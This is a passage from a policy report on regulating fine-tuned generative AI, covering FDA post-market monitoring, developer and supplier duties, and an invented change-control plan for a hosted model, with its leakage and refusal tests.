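The FDA also asks, in Question 18, whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do part of this work.

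Innolitics strongly favours monitoring after release, arguing that it can find failures nobody predicted, whereas a study before approval measures one frozen version on one group of patients, at a time when the company has no revenue. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical. The FDA has suggested in earlier guidance that later data could make up for uncertainty at approval, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Current quality rules require a maker to re-verify a released device after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift without such a change.

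The cost of the exchange is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached real work. Suppose the second hospital produces 3,000 letters a month, and 1 per cent of drafts normally contain a drug error. An unnoticed change triples that rate. Pharmacists check a random sample each month and raise the alarm if they find a set number of errors:

| Letters checked per month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of noticing the tripled rate in a month |
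|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5 | About 2% | 47% |
| 300 | 8 | About 1% | 68% |
| 600 | 12 | About 2% | 95% |

With 150 checks a month, the alarm would take a little over two months on average to go off. In that time, the tool would draft roughly 130 more faulty letters than usual. That may be a reasonable trade-off for misplaced headings, or where a doctor reliably catches mistakes, but it is a poor one for errors that could kill someone before the next monthly check.

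### Responses to the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, received more than 500, with widely varying advice. Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That doesn't settle which company should be responsible when one trained the model and another fine-tuned it. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA would make device manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though clinicians, hospitals and insurers may have a role.

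Businesses were more concerned about where to draw the lines between risk levels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but calls for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, fears that small differences in how makers describe their devices could greatly change the regulatory burden. Fine-tuning could produce such a difference by accident. For example, a model that changes from writing "ask your doctor about this drug" to "stop taking this drug" has become more directive without gaining any new function.

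Formal guidance may be years away, as it was after the 2019 discussion paper. But Covington notes that the first change control plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. The FDA may again work out its policy through decisions on individual devices.

### Duties while the fine-tune is in use

For a tool outside the high-risk rules, most duties after release would have to come from the change plan and the contracts behind it.

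**Monitoring.** Doctors' corrections are easy to collect, because the supplier's software can record every edit to a draft. A sudden rise in edits to drug lists suggests a fault. A fall could mean that the letters have improved or that busy doctors have stopped reading them carefully, so the plan also needs independent checks of a random sample. The hospital can reduce the risk to patients' privacy by sending the developer counts of errors instead of the letters.

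Original and downstream developers should report safety incidents to each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers report them to the original developer, a regulator or both. But the original developer may discover a fault in the base model, such as confusing two drugs, that would affect every fine-tune built on it. EU food law handles a similar problem by requiring each business to know who supplied a product and who received it. When an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, the authorities can trace it to every finished food. A developer should likewise keep a list of the fine-tunes built on each model version, and the supplier should record which version drafted each letter so that the hospital can find the affected patients.

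**Rollback** only works if the earlier adapter and its base model are still available. The earlier version may also be out of date, so if the hospital has changed its template since then, the supplier should test that version on some recent letters before relying on it. Rollback doesn't correct letters that patients have already received, so the hospital still has to check those and contact anyone at risk.

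The parties should agree in advance what will trigger a suspension, because a supplier with a contract to protect will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Either company should be able to stop the tool at once, but both should have to agree before it restarts. If three of the 40 fine-tuned versions in a class fail in the same way, the class tests have probably missed something, and the developer should stop releasing new versions in that class until it knows what.

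A permission to fine-tune should end when the base model's weights change, however small the developer says the update is. LoRA training fits an adapter to one particular set of base weights. With new weights, the same adapter produces a model that nobody has tested, or doesn't fit at all because the matrices have a different shape.

The supplier then needs enough notice to train and test a replacement. If that takes four months and the developer gives only three months' notice, the hospital will spend a month without the tool or with an untested version. Urgent security fixes to the software around the model can't wait that long. The plan could let the developer install them immediately and require the supplier to rerun its tests within a few days.

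### Limits on accumulated change

Comparing every version with the original guards against small losses that add up over repeated retraining. But several parties can change the same product. Suppose the plan lets the tool differ from its original version on at most 5 per cent of decisions, such as which drugs a letter lists. If the supplier's new adapter, the developer's new filter and the hospital's revised prompt each change 2 per cent of decisions, each party sees a change well within the limit, but together they may have changed up to 6 per cent.

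The true total could be lower, because some changes may overlap or cancel out. The supplier should therefore test the complete product against the original instead of adding up the reports. That becomes difficult once the developer has retired the original base model, so at first release the supplier should save the original version's answers to many more cases than it needs at the time, for later comparisons.

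A permission should also expire, perhaps after two years, even if the product has stayed within every limit. Patients, drugs and hospital procedures change in ways that a comparison with the original can't reveal. If the product passes a full reassessment, the current version can become the new baseline. The reassessment should use absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of wrong doses, because measuring only the change since the last baseline would allow a little more deterioration at each renewal.

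### An approved update that upsets three other systems

Limits on one product can't protect the other products that depend on it. In CERRE's hospital example, the planned update to the surgical risk estimator could disrupt other systems besides the ward alarm. The new scores also go to a system that suggests how much anaesthetic to give during surgery and is more cautious with high-risk patients. A fourth system, which helps staff allocate beds and plan discharges, doesn't receive the scores but uses the alarm system's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

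Suppose the old estimator gave a 78-year-old woman a 12 per cent risk of serious complications, above the hospital's 10 per cent line for high-risk patients. The new one gives her 8 per cent, which is more accurate. The anaesthesia system now treats her less cautiously, and the ward alarm lets her blood pressure fall further before it sounds. The bed system may then give her lower priority for staying in intensive care. The makers of the anaesthesia and alarm systems had validated them with the old scores, which classed patients like her as high-risk, so the more accurate estimate could make her care worse.

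The four makers' ordinary procedures might not catch this. The estimator passed its tests because its predictions became more accurate. The other makers changed nothing, so their procedures didn't call for new tests. CERRE observes that the risk of the combined system may change even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification. It leaves open who should be responsible, but considers Article 72 of the AI Act particularly relevant. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Even so, each maker may see only its own system, and only the hospital has access to all four.

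The estimator's change plan could deal with much of this by listing the systems that use its scores and requiring that their makers receive old and new scores for the same patients before release. The hospital could also run both versions side by side for a few weeks while acting only on the old one. If 4 per cent of patients moved from one risk group to another, the other makers would know which cases to examine.

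Rollback has to cover the whole group too. If the alarm's maker adjusts the alarm's limits to the new scores and the estimator's maker then goes back to the old estimator, the alarm will be wrong again.

A shared base model could cause a similar problem without any data passing between the products. A hospital might buy four tools from four suppliers that all fine-tune the same model. When the developer retires that model, the four suppliers must replace their tools at about the same time, and each will probably have tested its replacement alongside the old versions of the other three. The hospital should ask them to stagger the replacements, which is possible only if the developer keeps the old model running long enough.

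## A worked plan for one hosted model

The plan below is for an invented model, Alder 2.1, which customers can fine-tune only on its developer's servers. The developer holds the permission, and an outside reviewer has approved the plan. All the numbers are illustrative, and anyone drafting a real plan would have to justify each limit for the products it covers.

### The baseline and the permitted classes

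The baseline is one exact set of weights with the developer's default system prompt and filters. Before opening the fine-tuning service, the developer tested this version and saved its answers. The baseline refused 960 of 1,000 dangerous requests. When the developer ran it twice on the same 1,000 multiple-choice and sorting questions, 7 decisions differed, so the tests can't detect changes much smaller than that.

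The plan permits three classes of fine-tune. The table follows the FDA's sample format, with one row for each class.

| Class and purpose | Data rules | Training limits | Tests | Release steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: answering one company's customers about its products, orders and returns | 1,000 to 10,000 of the company's own enquiries and replies from the last two years; staff check 200 | LoRA from the base model, up to 3 passes, anchoring required | Task, leakage and refusals; no invented promise in 368 enquiries | Release manager reads every lost refusal; the model handles 5% of enquiries in the first week |
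| Legal work: answering lawyers' questions, but not for courts or public authorities | 1,000 to 10,000 questions with answers that a lawyer has checked | LoRA from the base model, up to 3 passes, anchoring optional | Task, leakage and refusals; no invented case in 368 answers | Release manager reads every lost refusal; software checks each citation in use |
| Document sorting: assigning documents to a fixed list of categories, but not judging people | 500 to 5,000 labelled documents, with at least 20 in each category | LoRA from the base model, up to 5 passes, anchoring required | Task and leakage; no category loses more than 5 points of accuracy | Reviewer reads 20 training examples; software blocks any output not on the list |

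Anchoring, the training penalty for departing from the base model's decisions, is optional for legal work because it can reduce the improvement the customer wants. The sorting class has no refusal test because its software can output only category names.

The three general tests have these limits:

| Test | What the developer counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct answers to at least 400 cases, which the customer's staff mark without knowing which model wrote them | Significantly more than the base model |
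| Leakage | Decisions outside the declared scope that differ from the base model's | At most 36 of 1,000 |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests that the base model refused and the new version answers | At most 11 of 1,000, and none with usable instructions for serious harm |

The leakage limit is meant to rule out a true rate of 5 per cent or more. A customer may submit two versions for each request, so the plan splits the usual 5 per cent chance of a wrong pass evenly, allowing 2.5 per cent for each version. This lowers the limit from 38 changed decisions to 36 and raises the number of clean answers needed to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate from 299 to 368.

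The protocol has five steps:

1. The customer declares its class, purpose, users and scope. The scope may cover at most 15 per cent of the developer's general test traffic. The developer puts the declaration, the limits and the number of attempts in one file and publishes its hash.
2. The service checks the data and trains the new version.
3. The base model and the new version answer the same questions with the same system prompt. The developer draws the questions from a private pool, leaving out any it used for the customer's earlier attempt.
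4. The release manager compares the results with the limits and records every version, including those that fail.
5. Every three months, the developer tests the whole product, with its current adapter, prompt and filters, against answers it saved from the first release. At most 36 of 1,000 decisions outside the scope may have changed.

A permission expires after twelve months. It ends earlier if the purpose, the users or the base model's weights change, or if the product fails a quarterly test.

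### Four requests

The developer's log would contain these entries:

| Request | Decision | Record kept | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture retailer, customer service | Released | Hashed file, training data, settings, test answers, notes on three lost refusals | Developer's release manager |
| Legal publisher, contract questions | First version rejected, second released | Settings and results for both versions | Developer's release manager |
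| Recruitment agency, document sorting | Withheld and referred for individual review | Declared purpose, 20 training examples, test results, reason for referral | Developer's head of policy for the review; agency's director for its duties under EU law |
| Furniture retailer, seven months later | Permission ended | Notice to the retailer, shutdown date, saved answers, number of the new request | Developer's model manager for the notice; retailer's head of customer service for the replacement |

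The furniture retailer uploads 6,000 past enquiries with its staff's replies. The fine-tune's scope covers 3 per cent of the test traffic. Staff mark 284 of the base model's 400 answers as correct, and 332 of the new version's. Outside the scope, 21 of 1,000 decisions change. The new version invents no promises, but it answers three dangerous requests that the base model refused. The release manager reads those answers, finds nothing that anyone could use to cause serious harm, and signs the release. The retailer's head of customer service is then responsible for checking a sample of replies each week.

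The legal publisher trains its first version without anchoring. Correct answers rise from 340 to 385 out of 500, but 9 per cent of decisions outside the scope change (90 of 1,000). The publisher objects that general accuracy hasn't fallen, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The release manager still rejects the version because the plan limits all changes outside the scope, whether or not they are harmful.

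The publisher can't retest the same version hoping for a luckier sample, but it may train one more version. It could also ask for a router, a program that sends legal questions to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the base model. That would remove the leakage, but the router Usama and Qadir tried recognised only 63 to 77 per cent of in-scope questions, and so lost 10 to 25 per cent of the intended change. The publisher chooses anchoring instead, which in their experiments reduced the gain from a legal fine-tune of Qwen only from 8.1 to 6.9 points.

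The publisher's second version answers 380 of the 500 questions correctly, five fewer than the first. Only 24 of 1,000 new decisions change outside the scope, and the version passes the other tests too, so the release manager approves it. If it had failed, the request would have gone to individual review.

The recruitment agency declares that it will sort "incoming correspondence" into three categories. The software accepts the declaration, and the trained model passes every test for the sorting class, with only 12 of 1,000 decisions changed outside the scope. A reviewer then reads 20 training examples and finds that all of them are CVs and that the three categories are "interview", "reserve" and "reject".

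The plan doesn't allow the sorting class to be used for judging people, so the release manager withholds the model and refers the request for review. The test results are little help in that review, because none of the tests checked whether the model rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

Under EU law, the agency will be the provider of a high-risk system if it puts the tool into use. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as high-risk. The Commission also concludes that a tool that searches CVs and produces a shortlist qualifies for none of the exceptions in Article 6(3), given its tasks and its material influence on the outcome. The agency would therefore need its own conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

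The developer may have duties too. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in 2026, when someone turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

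A sentence in the plan may not exclude high-risk uses clearly enough. DLA Piper (2026) warns that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers of broadly marketed general-purpose systems may not be able to exclude these uses just with a carve-out in their terms of service. If the developer's website recommends Alder to HR departments, the exclusion in its plan may have little effect. The plan, the terms and the advertising all have to exclude the same uses.

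If the review ends in approval, the developer can hardly rely on the exclusion for this customer. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The head of policy should have that agreement, and the agency's tests for discrimination, before approving anything.

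The furniture retailer's permission ends seven months after release, when the developer replaces Alder 2.1 with Alder 2.2. The developer calls this a minor update, and the retailer's model has stayed within every limit, but the plan makes no exception for either. The service will not load the old adapter on Alder 2.2.

Before anyone fine-tunes the new model, the developer has to measure a new baseline and have the outside reviewer approve a new version of the plan. The developer could follow the FDA's advice on changing an authorised plan, which is to provide a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a copy with the changes tracked. The FDA focuses its review on what has changed most. If the classes and limits stay the same, Alder's reviewer can likewise spend most of the time on the new baseline.

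The retailer can reuse its 6,000 enquiries, but it has to train a new adapter and pass all the tests again. It should also compare the new tool's answers with those saved from the old one, because a new base model could change how the tool handles returns even if the fine-tune has no side effects. The developer's model manager gave four months' notice, which should be enough to do this before Alder 2.1 shuts down.

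### Where a reviewer should distrust the plan

A plan can fill in every cell of its table and still be too easy to pass if its scope is too wide. A scope that covered all traffic would let any fine-tune pass. If the legal publisher had been allowed to widen its scope after the first test to include any question about money, employment or public bodies, that might have removed 300 of the 1,000 test questions from the count, along with 70 of the 90 changed decisions. Leakage would then have been 20 out of 700, or 2.9 per cent, and the rejected version would have passed without any more training.

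Alder's plan prevents this with the hash and the 15 per cent cap. Usama and Qadir found that a wide scope is tempting even when a developer draws it before training. They used short pilot runs to predict which decisions would change, and would still have had to declare 19 to 40 per cent of traffic to keep leakage to 5 per cent. A reviewer should also test the program that decides which questions are in scope. If it wrongly classes a medical question as legal, a change in the answer won't count as leakage.

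**Limits chosen after the results** are harder to spot, because the finished plan looks the same. The reviewer should check that the developer published the hash before training, and that the hashed file contains the limits as well as the scope. Usama and Qadir's hashes left out the leakage limit. In one of their tests, they compensated by dividing the permitted error by 16, to cover four candidate models and four possible limits. If they had fixed the limit in advance, they would have needed to divide by only 4. For a 5 per cent limit and a test with no changed decisions, dividing by 16 instead of 4 raises the minimum number of questions from 86 to 113. Because the correction adds only 27 questions, a developer that forgot to record its limit has no good excuse for omitting the correction.

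The log should also show how often the developer has used each test question. Alder's developer has a private pool of 20,000 questions for the leakage test and draws 1,000 for each version. If it tests 200 versions a year, each question appears in about 10 tests, but with 8,000 versions it appears in about 400. By then, customers who compare their results may have learned a lot about the pool. The developer should retire questions after a set number of uses and reserve some that it never uses for routine decisions. Usama and Qadir reserved 11,951 questions until the end of their study. A legal fine-tune of a small Qwen model had gained 9.1 points on the development questions but gained only 6.2 on the reserved ones, though chance may explain part of the difference.

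A good leakage result also means little if the fine-tune has hardly learned anything. Three of Usama and Qadir's medical fine-tunes stayed within the 5 per cent limit on the held-out questions, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had improved at medicine. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a plan that treats the task test as optional.

**Combined changes** need their own test. Usama and Qadir's series of four ordinary fine-tunes altered 41.1 per cent of Llama's decisions outside all four scopes, a larger share than on Qwen. The order can matter too. In a different order, the ordinary fine-tunes had altered as many as 56.3 per cent of these decisions on Qwen at one point. A reviewer should ask for the dated results of the quarterly tests on the whole product.

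The customer-service class is the weakest part of Alder's plan, because its leakage test counts multiple-choice and sorting decisions while the product writes free text. Usama and Qadir trained a small Qwen model on maths problems and anchored it on multiple-choice questions. Its multiple-choice leakage was only 1.8 per cent, but 29.4 per cent of its short written answers to unrelated factual questions changed in substance. Anchoring on written answers as well reduced this to 12.3 per cent. Rerunning the unchanged model gave a figure of 5.9 per cent. The retailer's fine-tune could likewise pass the leakage test at 2.1 per cent and still answer many unrelated questions differently. The developer should anchor it on written replies too, and someone should read a sample of its answers to questions unrelated to furniture.
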